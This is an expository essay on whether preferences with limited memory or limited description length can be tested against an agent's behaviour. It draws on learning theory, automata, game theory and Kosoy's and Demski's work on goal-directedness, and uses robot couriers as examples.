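Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, give an example in which the VC dimension and the Popper dimension differ. Suppose someone claims that a flat plane can separate the men from the women in a population when each person is a point given by weight, height and waist size. The VC dimension is 4, because a plane can separate four suitably placed people however the sexes are distributed among them. But three people on a straight line can refute the claim. If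 a woman measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and another woman 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm, the man lies exactly halfway between the women. No plane can put him on one side and both of them on the other, so the Popper dimension is only 2.

The difference is even greater for limits on memory. Suppose a patrol robot walks identical laps of a building and returns after each lap to the same base state, which contains no clock or lap counter. When the observer offers a choice between carrying on and stopping, the robot carries on after lap one and stops after lap three. These two observations refute the claim that two memory states are enough.

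If a robot has two memory states, A and B, a lap can only leave both unchanged, swap them, send both to A or send both to B. In all four cases, three laps have the same effect as one, so the robot would be in the same enlarged state after lap three as after lap one and would have to make the same choice both times.

Two observations can refute a limit of any size in this way. With ten memory states, the robot's memory must enter a repeating cycle within nine laps, and the cycle can't be longer than ten laps. Since 2,520 is divisible by every whole number from 1 to 10, the memory must be the same after lap 2,529 as after lap nine. A robot that carries on after lap nine and stops after lap 2,529 therefore needs more than ten states. A single observation never refutes the claim, so the claim's Popper dimension is 1 whatever the limit. Its VC dimension is at least as large as the number of states.

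Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues (2021), in *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length*, use a measure equivalent to Popper's, called the *testing dimension*. It is the largest k such that a class of machines can produce every pattern of answers on every set of k strings, whereas VC dimension requires this for only one set of k strings. They also note that the VC dimension becomes infinite if the number of states is unlimited, even if the alphabet has only one letter.

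Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper had in mind a different activity from the one VC dimension describes. His scientist looks for the observations most likely to refute a theory, while standard machine learning theory deals with data the learner does not choose. Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, also describe falsification as active and this kind of learning as passive. They find a closer match to Popper in *membership queries*, where a learner chooses an example and asks for its label.

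An observer who controls the office can stage a morning on which only Bob asks for coffee and then offer the courier robot both choices, while one who only watches has to wait for such a morning. If Bob drinks coffee on one day in a hundred, the wait will average a hundred days, and even then the robot may not face the choice that would distinguish Bob's request from the others. For months, the data from watching could fit a memory that is too small.

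Passive data can instead support prediction. If histories arrive at random from a fixed source and the VC dimension is finite, a machine that fits enough of them will probably predict further cases from the same source well. The number of cases required grows in proportion to the VC dimension. But the machine may still be wrong about rare histories, and a critic trying to refute the claim would test those first.

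### Refutations that nobody can check quickly

The test with n + 1 histories requires a fairly complete set of observations. Data that someone else collected may have gaps, which can make it hard to tell whether the data refute a limit.

Suppose five histories, arranged in a ring, all end in the same base state. For each pair of neighbours, the observer has asked one question after only those two histories and received opposite answers. So neighbours need different memory states, but the data don't compare histories that aren't neighbours. If there were only two memory states, they would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with five histories. The data therefore refute the claim that two memory states are enough, even though they don't show that any three of the histories are pairwise distinguishable.

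With more histories, checking whether a small memory is enough is like colouring a map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Each memory state is a colour, and two histories need different colours if the data distinguish them. If any set of pairs may need different colours, it is hard to decide whether a given number of colours is enough when that number is above two.

Mark Gold proved in 1978 that the corresponding problem for automata is hard in the same sense. In *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016), the analyst has a finite list of inputs, each with the output that followed, and must decide whether any machine with at most n states agrees with the whole list. This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed machine by running it on the data, but no known method can always determine in reasonable time whether a suitable machine exists. *Learning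 from positive and negative examples* gives a new proof for machines that read only two letters. The problem remains hard even when all the data come from one long run of a single machine.

The difficulty disappears when the data are complete. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin found an efficient method for data that include every string up to a given length. From such data, the analyst can tell which histories have the same consequences. Dana Angluin showed that the problem becomes hard again if even a small fraction of the strings is missing.

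*Tractable Falsifiability* (Gradwohl and Shmaya, 2013) argues that a good theory should exclude some observations, and that whenever evidence contradicts the theory, there should be a short proof of the contradiction. The paper imagines a plaintiff who presents a court with evidence against a theory and an argument that the two conflict. The court has limited time to check the argument. A theory is *tractably falsifiable* if, for any evidence that contradicts it, there is an argument that the court can check in time that grows only polynomially with the amount of evidence. Finding the argument may take much longer.

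The theory that a person always picks the highest option in a single ranking meets this standard. If someone's choices don't fit any ranking, they contain a cycle, such as picking tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. The plaintiff only has to point to the cycle. Gradwohl and Shmaya contrast this with the theory that each choice is the highest option in one of a person's two rankings. Checking whether choices fit this theory is NP-complete. If NP differs from coNP, as is widely believed, then some choices contradict the theory but no short proof can show it.

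The same reasoning applies to the claim that n memory states are enough. If the data fit the claim, the analyst can prove it by producing an n-state machine that fits them. If they don't, a critic has to show that no such machine exists, and under the same conjecture, some data sets have no short proof of this. These data still contradict the claim, but a critic may have no practical way to show it.

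This is a worst case, and a critic who can choose the questions can avoid it. If an agent needs more than n memory states, there are n + 1 pairwise distinguishable histories at some base state. A table of the agent's choices after those histories is a short proof that n states are not enough. With a limit of ten, the court would make 55 comparisons to check that every two of the 11 rows differ. Gradwohl and Shmaya note more generally that some predictions of a theory can be easy to check even if the theory as a whole is not tractably falsifiable.

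The court could also question the plaintiff. With enough rounds of questions, a plaintiff with unlimited computing power can convince the court of any true refutation of an NP-complete theory, with as small a chance of error as the court likes. Unlimited computing power is a large assumption, so questioning helps less in practice than a better set of observations would.

### Naming the limit before looking

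Each of these refutations applies only to a particular limit, so an analyst can avoid it by raising the limit after seeing the data. When the three mornings refute the claim that two memory states are enough, the analyst can say that three are enough, and after the fourth morning, that four are. Observed choices can refute each of these claims, but they can't refute the claim that some finite number is enough, because a machine that stores every observed history always fits.

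The analyst doesn't have to guess the exact number of memory states in advance. A machine with three states also counts as a machine with at most ten, so the analyst can set a maximum and then look for the smallest machine within it. The base state and the list of events must also stay fixed. Otherwise the analyst could respond to the three mornings by adding "Ann is waiting" to the base state and still claim that two memory states are enough.

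Suppose an analyst limits a machine with a two-letter alphabet to ten states, and an observer collects yes/no answers for 100 different strings. There are 2^100 possible sets of answers, and by the counting argument fewer than 2^58 of them fit any machine within the limit. If the answers were random, the chance of a fit would be less than one in four trillion, so a fit would be strong evidence of some regularity in the agent's behaviour. With only ten strings of the harmless kind, some machine within the limit would fit any set of answers.

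Observed choices can refute the claim that a small memory is enough only if someone has said beforehand how many states count as small. Otherwise, if the smallest machine that fits the 100 answers has forty states, the analyst could still call forty small. Finding a ten-state machine that fits would be informative even without a set limit, because random answers would almost never allow it.

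## What does a preference with a small memory predict about behaviour?

An observer can't always offer an agent a choice between two futures, and often the only evidence is the agent's behaviour. To learn about the agent's preferences from its behaviour, the observer has to know which policies are best for preferences with a small memory. Limiting the preference to n memory states rules out exactly the same policies as limiting the policy to n memory states, provided that the agent discounts rewards, sees the whole base state and is never indifferent, and that rewards may depend on actions.

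A policy *runs on* n memory states if a machine with n memory states can produce it. Like the machines for preferences, this machine updates its memory using the current base state, the action and the next base state. Each action depends only on the current base state and memory state.

### From preferences to policies

Suppose there are finitely many base states and actions, and an agent's preference has n memory states. Its ranking of futures then depends on the past only through the base state and the memory state. (Futures here include gambles, because actions can have uncertain effects.) As Hahn and colleagues noted, the agent needs no other information to act well. The proof has three steps:

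1. After each history, at least one policy for the rest of the run is best. Since the ranking depends only on the base state and memory state, the actions that can begin a best policy are the same after every history that ends in the same pair.
2. For each pair, choose one of these actions. Together the choices form a policy that runs on n memory states.
3. An agent that has followed this policy for T steps could still switch to a best policy and lose nothing overall. If it never switches, it can therefore lose only rewards that come after step T. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, these are worth at most 100 × 0.99^T. The loss is no larger than this for any T, so it is zero.

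The courier robot can therefore act on its one flag, and more memory would not improve its score.

### From policies to preferences

The converse uses a variant of Shah's utility function for arbitrary policies. Given any policy that runs on n memory states, the reward is 0 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets a total of 0, and an agent with any chance of departing from it has a negative expected total, so no other policy does as well. The machine that runs the policy can also compute the rewards, so this preference needs at most n memory states.

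Penalties require less memory here than Shah's rewards for compliance, which can need an extra state to record whether the agent has ever departed from the policy.

If a preference has only one best policy, and that policy needs at least n memory states, then the preference needs at least n too. By the first result, if the preference needed fewer, some best policy would run on fewer than n states, which the only best policy can't do.

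A policy is uniquely optimal for some preference with at most n memory states if and only if it can be carried out with at most n memory states. Uniqueness matters because an agent that is indifferent between all futures has a one-state preference, and every policy is optimal for it. An agent with a unique optimal policy also never needs to choose at random, since it would be willing to randomise between two actions only if they were equally good.

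### The twitching robot passes

Consider again the robot that twitches left or right ten times while its base state never changes. With n memory states, its memory passes through some states once and then goes round a loop, and the lead-in and the loop together contain at most n states. The number of possible sequences follows from this:

| Limit on memory states | Possible sequences, out of 1,024 |
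|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 126 |
| 9 | 1,022 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

With two memory states, the robot can twitch the same way every time, alternate, or twitch once in one direction and then always in the other. With nine states, the only sequences it cannot produce are nine lefts followed by a right and nine rights followed by a left.

The limit excludes complicated twitching but allows simple twitching. A robot that wants only to twitch left for ever needs one memory state, while a courier that serves ten people needs 1,024. A small limit therefore does not separate purposeful agents from pointless ones. Counting memory states also cannot show that a utility function is simpler than the policy it explains, because in this construction the two counts are equal.

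### Utility functions that can't mention actions

An analyst might let utility depend only on the sequence of base states, on the grounds that a preference for one's own movements isn't really about the world. This often changes nothing. If each action leads to a different next base state, the analyst can penalize arriving in a state instead of taking the action that leads there. For example, a robot whose base state includes the position of its arm can want the arm to be in exactly the positions that its twitches produce. If the twitches don't affect the base state, the robot must be indifferent between them.

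Uncertain effects make a bigger difference. In the two-state example from Thiébaux and colleagues, the agent can try two actions from s0, which lead to s1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. Either action can be the unique best, depending on the scores for reaching s1 and for staying in s0. If these scores are 1 and −1, the 0.5 action has an expected score of 0 and the 0.1 action −0.8. If they are −9 and 1, the 0.1 action has an expected score of 0 and the 0.5 action −4.

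Suppose a third action leads to s1 with probability 0.3. Whatever the scores, its expected score is a weighted average of the other two, so it can't be strictly better than both. Memory doesn't change this, because an agent that cares only about base states wants the same things after reaching s1 whichever action took it there. So a robot that always takes the third action can't be maximizing expected utility over base states without ever being indifferent, however much memory it has.

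The same holds for any action whose effects are a probability mixture of the effects of other actions. For policies that never take such actions, suitable scores for next base states can replace the penalties, and the equivalence with policy memory still holds. But this restriction excludes cases like that of a parent with one sweet and two children, who may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright. No utility function over who gets the sweet can express that preference.

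### Goals without discounting

Many goals, such as keeping a machine safe for ever, don't discount the future. For these goals, the third step of the first proof can fail.

Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that has to keep visiting two laboratories forever. It ranks futures the same way after every history, so its preference has a minimal memory of one state. Suppose the robot stands at a junction between the two laboratories. A perfect policy can begin with going to either the clean laboratory or the dirty one, but if the robot makes the same choice every time, it visits only one of them. To keep visiting both, it must either choose at random or use two memory states to alternate.

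Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, observes that random choice can replace memory for goals of this kind. A robot that tosses a coin at the junction visits both laboratories infinitely often with probability one. Hahn and colleagues also mention a version with no best policy. In this version, the robot has to pay for decontamination after passing through the dirty area, and because it discounts future costs, it can always save a little by delaying the next visit.

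### Which preferences need no memory in play

Gimbert and Zielonka (2005), in *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*, identified the preferences that agents can pursue without memory in a large class of environments. In their games, two players, Max and Min, move a token along the edges of a finite graph forever. The token's position is the base state and determines who moves next. Each edge has a colour. Max's preference is a ranking of infinite sequences of colours, and Min's is the reverse.

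Gimbert and Zielonka proved that both players have best strategies that depend only on the token's position, in every such game, if and only if both rankings are *monotone* and *selective*.

A ranking is monotone if no change in the past can reverse how it orders two sets of futures. A finite automaton must be able to describe each set, and one set ranks above another if it contains a future that is better than every future in the other. Gimbert and Zielonka give the example of a player who wants the running average of their scores to peak as high as possible. The player can choose between a score of 2 followed by zeros forever and a score of 1 at every step.

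- After four zeros, the 2 brings the average to a peak of 2/5 = 0.4, while the steady 1s bring it ever closer to 1. The steady 1s are better.
- After four 1s, the 2 brings the average to a peak of 6/5 = 1.2, while the steady 1s keep it at 1. The 2 is better.

If both pasts lead to the same position on the graph, a player without memory has to make the same choice after both, and that choice will be wrong after one of them. The proof that monotony is necessary uses such a graph.

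A ranking is selective if a player gains nothing by switching between different kinds of loop. At a position with two kinds of loop and an exit, mixing the loops must never beat all three simpler plans: using only one kind, using only the other, or leaving at once. The laboratory robot's ranking is monotone, because the past doesn't affect it, but it isn't selective, because the robot succeeds only by switching.

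### Why a long past may not matter

Under monotony, a strict ranking can become a tie but cannot reverse. Suppose a robot has to reach a target at least once. Before it gets there, it prefers futures that include the target, and afterwards it is indifferent, so the preference has two memory states. But its policy needs only one memory state, because the robot loses nothing by acting as though it had never reached the target.

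Some goals depend on a running total of the whole past and still need no memory to pursue. Suppose a controller must never draw water from an empty tank, and the base state doesn't record the water level. Each level allows different futures, so if the tank has no maximum level, the preference has infinitely many memory states. In each base state, however, some move requires the least water for the controller to continue safely forever. That move is safe whenever any move is, so the controller can make it without knowing the level.

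*Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) gives the general rule for goals that consist of avoiding certain histories, when each position offers finitely many moves. An agent needs no memory exactly when the sets of acceptable futures are nested, meaning that of any two histories after which success is still possible, one allows every future that the other allows. For example, a car with a fuller tank can make every trip it could make with an emptier one.

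The sets are no longer nested if the tank can also overflow. Suppose it holds ten litres, and the controller reaches a junction with eleven routes, numbered 0 to 10. Route j draws j litres and then adds ten. If the tank contains i litres, it has too little for route j when j is greater than i, and it overflows when j is less than i. Only route i is safe, so the controller needs 11 memory states, one for each level from 0 to 10. The preference has 12 states because it has one more for failure, after which all futures are equally bad.

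### A fixed memory for every environment

In *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020), Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues extended the theorem to players with memory. They use a *memory skeleton*, a finite automaton that reads colours and is the same for every graph. A strategy combines the skeleton with a rule that chooses each move based on the token's position and the skeleton's state.

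They proved that strategies based on a given skeleton are good enough for both players, in every game, if and only if both rankings are monotone and selective relative to that skeleton. Relative monotony applies only to pasts that leave the skeleton in the same state, and relative selectivity only to loops that return the skeleton to the state in which they began. With a one-state skeleton, this is Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem. If an agent has no opponent, it is enough to check the agent's own ranking. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (2021) extends the approach to games that include chance.

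Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen and the post room at least once each. After visiting only the kitchen, it prefers a future with the post room to one with the kitchen, and after visiting only the post room it prefers the opposite. The ranking isn't monotone, so some memory is necessary. The preference has four memory states: neither room, kitchen only, post room only, and both. Bouyer and colleagues show that the smallest skeleton that suffices for this kind of goal has three states. In their construction, "kitchen only" and "both" share a state, because if a robot that has visited both rooms keeps looking for the post room, it still meets the goal.

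The table compares the two kinds of memory. The last column gives the memory that a policy without random choices needs in the most demanding finite environment.

| Goal | Memory states in the preference | Memory states in a best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one target once | 2 | 1 |
| Never draw from an empty tank | infinitely many | 1 |
| Never empty or overfill a ten-litre tank | 12 | 11 |
| Reach each of two targets once | 4 | 3 |
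| Keep visiting two laboratories for ever | 1 | 2 |

When an agent doesn't discount, the memory visible in its policy can be larger or smaller than the memory of its preference. The number of memory states also depends on what the memory can read. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (2022) describes a goal that needs two memory states if the memory can read the exact moves and three if it can read only the colours.

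Bouyer and colleagues point out that their conditions test a given skeleton but don't help anyone find one, or find the smallest.

### A goal that needs infinite memory only against an opponent

The skeleton has to be the same for every graph. Without that requirement, a player might need only finite memory in each game it plays alone and still need infinite memory against an opponent. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which each edge adds an integer, which may be negative, to a running total. Max wins if the total climbs to infinity or equals zero infinitely often.

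When Min has no choices, Max can always manage with finite memory:

1. If Max can reach a loop that increases the total, it wins by going round that loop for ever.
2. Otherwise, Max can win only by a route on which the total is zero infinitely often. The graph has finitely many edges, so this route must use some edge twice with the total at zero both times.
3. Max can repeat the stretch between those two moments for ever. It only has to store one finite route.

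Bouyer and colleagues prove that Min also needs only finite memory when Max has no choices.

Max and Min now play each other by moving a token between two rooms. Max decides when the token leaves the first room, and each step it stays there subtracts 1 from the total. Min decides when it leaves the second, where each step adds 1. Bouyer and colleagues set the numbers so that the moves between the rooms cancel out over a round trip. With infinite memory, Max wins by keeping the token in the first room until the total is zero and then sending it to the second. The total then climbs to infinity if Min keeps the token there for ever, and keeps returning to zero if Min keeps sending it back.

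Suppose instead that Max has ten memory states. Nothing changes in its room except the total, which it can't see. If it decides to stay ten times in a row, its memory must repeat a state, so it stays forever and loses. It can therefore subtract at most 9 on any visit that ends with it leaving. Min raises the total to 100, and does so again whenever Max hands over the token. The total then stays between about 90 and 100, so it neither returns to zero nor climbs to infinity. The same plan defeats any finite memory if Min picks a large enough number.

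Max's preference has infinitely many memory states. From a total of 3, Max wins if the next moves subtract 3 and all later moves leave the total unchanged, but the same moves lose from a total of 4. When Max plays alone, the graph limits how high Max has to count, so an observer who watched only such games would see a finite memory every time.

Randour reports a theorem, proved with Bouyer and Vandenhove, about goals that a player either achieves or doesn't. A finite memory skeleton is enough for both players in all infinite graphs exactly when a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences can recognize success. Maximizing the average score per step takes no memory on a finite graph, but Randour notes that it can take infinite memory on an infinite one.

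### Memory for hidden facts and for learning

In all these examples, the agent sees the complete base state. If it sees only part of that state, its policy may need memory to keep track of its beliefs about the state, even if its preference needs none.

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that earns 1 point for each cookie it eats. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in either the blue room or the green room, and the agent can see only the room it is in. A reward machine with one state predicts these rewards perfectly, so the preference for cookies needs no added memory. But an agent that forgets whether it has pressed the button, or whether it has already looked in the blue room, will waste a lot of time. One optimal policy uses three memory states: press the button, look in the blue room, and go to the green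 room if the blue one was empty.

An agent that knows how its environment works can summarize its history in a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After pressing the button, the cookie agent gives each room a probability of one half. If it then finds the blue room empty, it gives the green room a probability of one. The agent needs only its belief state to choose the best action, but there may be infinitely many possible belief states.

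Learning has a similar effect. Suppose a robot wants as many full cups as possible but doesn't know how reliable its two coffee machines are. If machine A has failed three times and machine B never has, it uses B. If the records are reversed, it uses A. The robot wants the same thing in both cases, and what it remembers is evidence about the machines. An observer who mistook the reversal for a change in preference would wrongly conclude that the preference needs more than one memory state.

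Preferences with different numbers of memory states can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a robot courier takes coffee to Ann's office at half past nine if she asked at nine, and otherwise doesn't. It may want to serve people who have asked, in which case its preference has two memory states. Or it may want to serve anyone who is at their desk, and treat the request as a sign that Ann is in because it can't see into her office. Its preference would then have one memory state. An observer could distinguish the two explanations by giving the robot a camera in Ann's office. If it wants to serve people at their desks, it will stop paying attention to old requests.

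### Testing three assumptions at once

A prediction about behaviour rests on at least three assumptions: that the preference has at most n memory states, that the agent acts optimally, and that the observer's model of the environment is right. The model covers what the agent can see, what it already knows and how its actions affect events. If the agent's behaviour requires more than n memory states, at least one assumption is false, but the behaviour alone doesn't show which. Economists call this a joint-hypothesis problem. To test whether share prices reflect all available information, they also need a model of normal returns, and a test may fail because that model is wrong.

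A successful prediction is also ambiguous. A courier that wants to serve everyone who has asked, but can't store requests, may behave exactly like one that doesn't care who has asked, and then an observer can't tell them apart by their actions alone. In both cases, the penalty construction guarantees that some preference with no more memory than the courier's policy makes that policy's behaviour uniquely optimal.

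The observer has to check the assumptions separately. Offering complete futures instead of actions removes the influence of hidden facts, but only if the futures really are complete. On the three mornings with Ann and Bob, "take the cup to Ann" was not a complete description unless the robot knew whether she was in. Other tasks can provide evidence about the agent's abilities. If the courier reliably remembers which doors it has locked, poor memory is less likely to be why it ignores requests for coffee.

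## Does limiting description length work better than limiting the number of states?

A limit on memory states can exclude a preference that takes one sentence to describe. For example, the courier robot that serves ten people needs 1,024 memory states, but its preference is just to bring coffee to people who have asked and are still waiting. A limit on description length would allow this preference and still exclude haphazard ones that need the same number of states. But this limit is harder to define, and a critic may be unable to prove that a preference exceeds it.

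### Where the measures disagree

The courier's memory responds to a request from each of the ten people and a delivery to each, which makes 20 kinds of event. A short program can run this memory by keeping one flag per person, set when that person makes a request and cleared when they receive a delivery. With a million people, the memory would have 2^1,000,000 states, but the only change to the program would be from "10" to "1000000".

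Most machines with 1,024 states have no such pattern. To describe an arbitrary one, an analyst has to list which state follows each combination of state and event. The list has 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 entries of 10 bits each, or 204,800 bits. Renumbering the states doesn't change what the machine does, so an encoding that ignores the numbering can save about 8,800 bits, which leaves roughly 196,000. Fewer than one machine in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than that, because there are too few short programs.

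A preference can also have a long description but need no memory. Suppose a robot moves around a floor with a million tiles, and each tile gives a reward of 0 or 1 without any pattern. The base state records the robot's position, so the preference is already state-based, but describing it takes about a million bits. By contrast, the courier that keeps an unlimited count of the cups it owes has a one-line rule but needs infinitely many memory states.

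### What has to be short?

Limiting only the length of the rule that updates the memory would let every preference pass, because the short rule "add the latest event to the list" stores the whole history. All the complexity would move into the reward function that reads the list.

So the analyst has to count the reward function too. But a limit of 10,000 bits on the whole preference would then exclude the robot on the tiled floor, whose preference doesn't depend on the past.

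One way out is to count only what the past adds. The analyst starts with a table of the rewards the agent would receive if nothing had happened before, and measures the shortest program that extends this table to every history. For the robot on the tiled floor, the program only has to ignore the past. For the courier, it has to describe the flags and their effect on the rewards. For a preference that depends on the past in some arbitrary way, it may be enormous. (The rewards in the table need a fixed number of decimal places. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the preference unchanged, so an analyst could otherwise hide a long program in the digits of that number.)

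### Rewarding the policy again

The penalty construction, which makes a policy optimal by penalizing every departure from it, is also a problem for a limit on description length. If the shortest program for a policy has L bits, a program for the penalties can run it and compare its output with the agent's action. The resulting utility function is at most L + c bits long, where c is the fixed number of bits needed for the comparison.

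A limit on the length of the utility function therefore can't exclude any policy whose description is at least c bits shorter than the limit. With a lower limit, the policy passes only if some shorter utility function also makes it optimal.

If a program can compute the best policy from descriptions of the goal and the environment, then "the best policy for this goal in this environment" also describes the policy. The goal's description can therefore be shorter than the policy's shortest description by little more than the length of the environment's description. For example, a table of directions for escaping a large maze is much longer than the goal "reach the exit", but someone with a map can replace the table with "take the shortest path to the exit".

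The limit still excludes many sequences. If the twitching robot twitches 1,000 times, there are 2^1,000 possible sequences, and fewer than 2^501 of them have a program of 500 bits or less. But the excluded sequences are irregular, and a robot that always twitches left easily meets the limit. With only ten twitches, the limit may exclude nothing, because a program can contain the whole sequence.

### Simple goals or simple policies

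Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an exchange with Ngo that assuming simplicity could restore content to utility theory. He accepted that utility functions over complete histories can justify any behaviour, but he thought that someone who expects simple goals and beliefs will predict very different actions from someone who expects simple policies.

Suppose two observers have watched a robot take coffee from the kitchen to various offices, and want to predict its route to a new office. The robot may follow a separate rule for each office, or it may want the coffee to arrive and use a map to plan its route. Suppose each rule takes 20 bits to describe, the goal and the map together take 200, and a program for planning routes takes 300.

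- The first observer looks for the shortest policy and has to count the planning program, so planning costs 500 bits. It becomes the shorter explanation once the robot has served more than 25 offices.
- The second observer looks for the simplest goal and beliefs, and takes planning for granted. Separate rules still cost about 20 bits each, since a utility function can reward following them. Planning costs only 200 bits and is the shorter explanation after more than 10 offices.

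When the robot has served between 11 and 24 offices, the observers accept different explanations, and only the second has a reason to expect a sensible route to the new office. This disagreement is temporary, because the second observer's advantage is at most the 300 bits of the planning program. After 26 offices, both expect the robot to plan. So Demski is right that the two kinds of simplicity can lead to different predictions, but the difference should disappear if there is enough varied evidence and no penalty for computing time.

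Demski expected simple goals and beliefs to work better for predicting people in unusual situations, at least when they have time to think. People describe each other in terms of goals and beliefs as well as habits and norms, and he suspected they wouldn't use goals and beliefs if habits and norms predicted behaviour well enough. For AI, he took the claim to be that highly capable agents tend to behave in ways that a simple utility function can explain. He acknowledged that the usual coherence arguments don't establish this, and he wasn't sure what would.

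Ngo agreed that simple goals and simple models of the world would generalize better than simple policies, but he credited this to the everyday theory of goals and beliefs rather than to utility theory. For example, he said that many people have *deontological* goals, which concern following rules such as "never lie" rather than producing good outcomes, but that utility theory makes these goals very complicated. He also pointed out that people have goals about their own goals, whereas utility theory assigns value to only one type of thing.

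Demski replied that deontological rules are essentially about policies, because they label actions as good or bad. He said a simple policy is often the better way to describe an agent. He also thought utility theory is roughly what people get when they try to make talk of goals precise. Ngo did not think precision was enough, and he said behaviourism was more formal than intuitive psychology but less correct.

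Whether a utility function for "never lie" is complicated depends on what it can refer to. If it can refer to actions, "−1 for every lie" is hardly longer than the rule itself. If it can refer only to the state of the world afterwards, it has to identify lies by the traces they leave, which may be very hard to describe. Ngo's example is therefore a problem mainly for utility functions over states. "Keep your promises" also needs memory, but one flag per promise has a short description.

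### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, has proposed a definition that excludes utility functions made to fit a policy. It compares the complexity of an agent's goal with the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is a positive number, if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

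C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

In words, any policy that does as well as this one must be at least g bits more complex than the goal and the beliefs put together. The terms are as follows:

- U is a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, and each reward may depend on the whole history of actions and observations.
- ζ is the agent's *prior*, meaning its initial beliefs about how the environment will respond.
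- C is a measure of complexity that counts computation as well as length.
- ζ₀ is a reference prior in which an environment is less probable the more complex its program is. Each program's probability is proportional to 2^(−C).
- D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how much of the reference prior is missing from the agent's beliefs. If ζ is a mixture that gives ζ₀ a weight of 1/1,024, this term is at most 10 bits. An agent that is certain of something arbitrary pays a high price here.

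To calculate C, Kosoy imagines a program that outputs a circuit, which runs an automaton with finitely many states. C depends on five quantities: the length of the program, the size of the circuit, the time the program takes to produce the circuit, the space it needs to do so, and the space the circuit needs to run. The space the circuit needs is the larger of its depth and the logarithm of the number of automaton states. Kosoy takes logarithms of the two quantities that represent time (the circuit's size and the program's running time), then computes a weighted sum of all five. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search over n unknown bits adds about as much to C as writing those bits into the program.

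For a utility function, the program similarly outputs a discount factor, a circuit that updates an automaton, and a circuit that gives a reward for each of the automaton's states. C therefore combines both ways of measuring memory, but the number of states enters only through its logarithm. The courier's 1,024 memory states would add at most 10 bits to the space term before weighting.

Suppose the goal takes 500 bits to describe, the beliefs take 100, and every policy that does as well takes at least 20,000. The agent's score, g, is then at least 19,400. Suppose the analyst instead uses a utility function that rewards following the policy. That function has to contain the policy, so if the policy takes 20,000 bits, the function takes about the same. The policy itself is one of the policies that do as well, so g can't be much above zero.

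In the discussion of the proposal, a critic pointed out that such a function can make any deterministic policy optimal while being longer than the policy by only a small wrapper program. Kosoy answered that the utility function has to be much shorter than the policy. The critic objected that any way of compressing the reward function also compresses the policy, so the policy could never be much longer. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the contrived reward function but said that it doesn't hold for others, which is why her definition favors those.

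### The version without computing costs

The unbounded version of the definition replaces C with K, ordinary description length, and replaces ζ₀ with the *Solomonoff prior*, which includes every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Kosoy first thought this version would fail, because the phrase "the best policy for U and ζ" describes the policy and is barely longer than the descriptions of U and ζ. She later corrected herself. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so this phrase doesn't provide a program for the policy.

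In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy gives a related formula:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

M is a universal machine (one that can run any program) and determines the agent's prior. The minimum is over all policies that do at least as well as π, as judged by U and that prior. "Sup" means the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest. A computable policy can't score much more than its description length, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests thinking of the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

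Because of this ceiling, a policy with n states scores at most on the order of n log n if the sets of actions and observations are fixed. Kosoy leaves open whether any policies come close. Our courier is an agent with a clear purpose and has 1,024 memory states, but its score must be low because its program is short.

Very capable agents may score low too. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a general planning program that can approximate the best policy to any precision. Its description consists of the goal, a fixed planning method and a number that sets the precision. Short expressions can represent very large numbers, so extreme precision adds only a few bits. The policy would pursue its goal extraordinarily well, but its description would be hardly longer than the goal's. Kosoy agreed that this is an important problem and said she expects the unbounded version to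 be only a toy model. A realistic version would penalize computation, as her earlier definition does.

### From goal-directedness to history dependence

Kosoy's score doesn't measure how much a preference depends on the past. A robot that wants to be in a certain room and a robot that wants to repay favours in the order it received them could both score high, since U may depend on the whole history.

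To apply the definition here, an analyst could fix a base state and calculate the score twice, once with all utility functions and once with only the state-based ones. The difference is the number of bits of explanation lost by using only state-based functions. If it is close to zero, a state-based goal explains the policy about as well as any other. The analyst can set a limit on how large the difference may be.

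The version with computing costs offers a more direct measure because each of its utility functions has its own automaton. The analyst could take the utility function that gives the highest score and count the states of its automaton. Some of these states may only keep track of the base state, so the analyst would have to remove them before comparing the count with the minimal memory.

The difference between the two scores can't be much larger than the total score. For a simple courier robot with one flag, both scores are close to zero, so the difference is too, even though the robot's preference clearly depends on the past. The method is therefore useful only for agents whose behaviour is much more complicated than their goals.

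### Easy to confirm, hard to refute

A limit on description length has one clear advantage for testing. There are only 2^(n+1) − 1 programs of at most n bits, counting the empty one, so by the same counting argument as for automata, the VC dimension of the claim is at most n. With a limit of 100 bits, any 101 questions have some set of answers that would refute the claim.

This holds for any questions, even if no option appears in more than one of them. Unlike a limit on states, a limit on length restricts the ranking itself as well as how it changes between histories. It can therefore rule out some observations even when they are all made after a single history, but it also excludes complicated preferences that need no memory.

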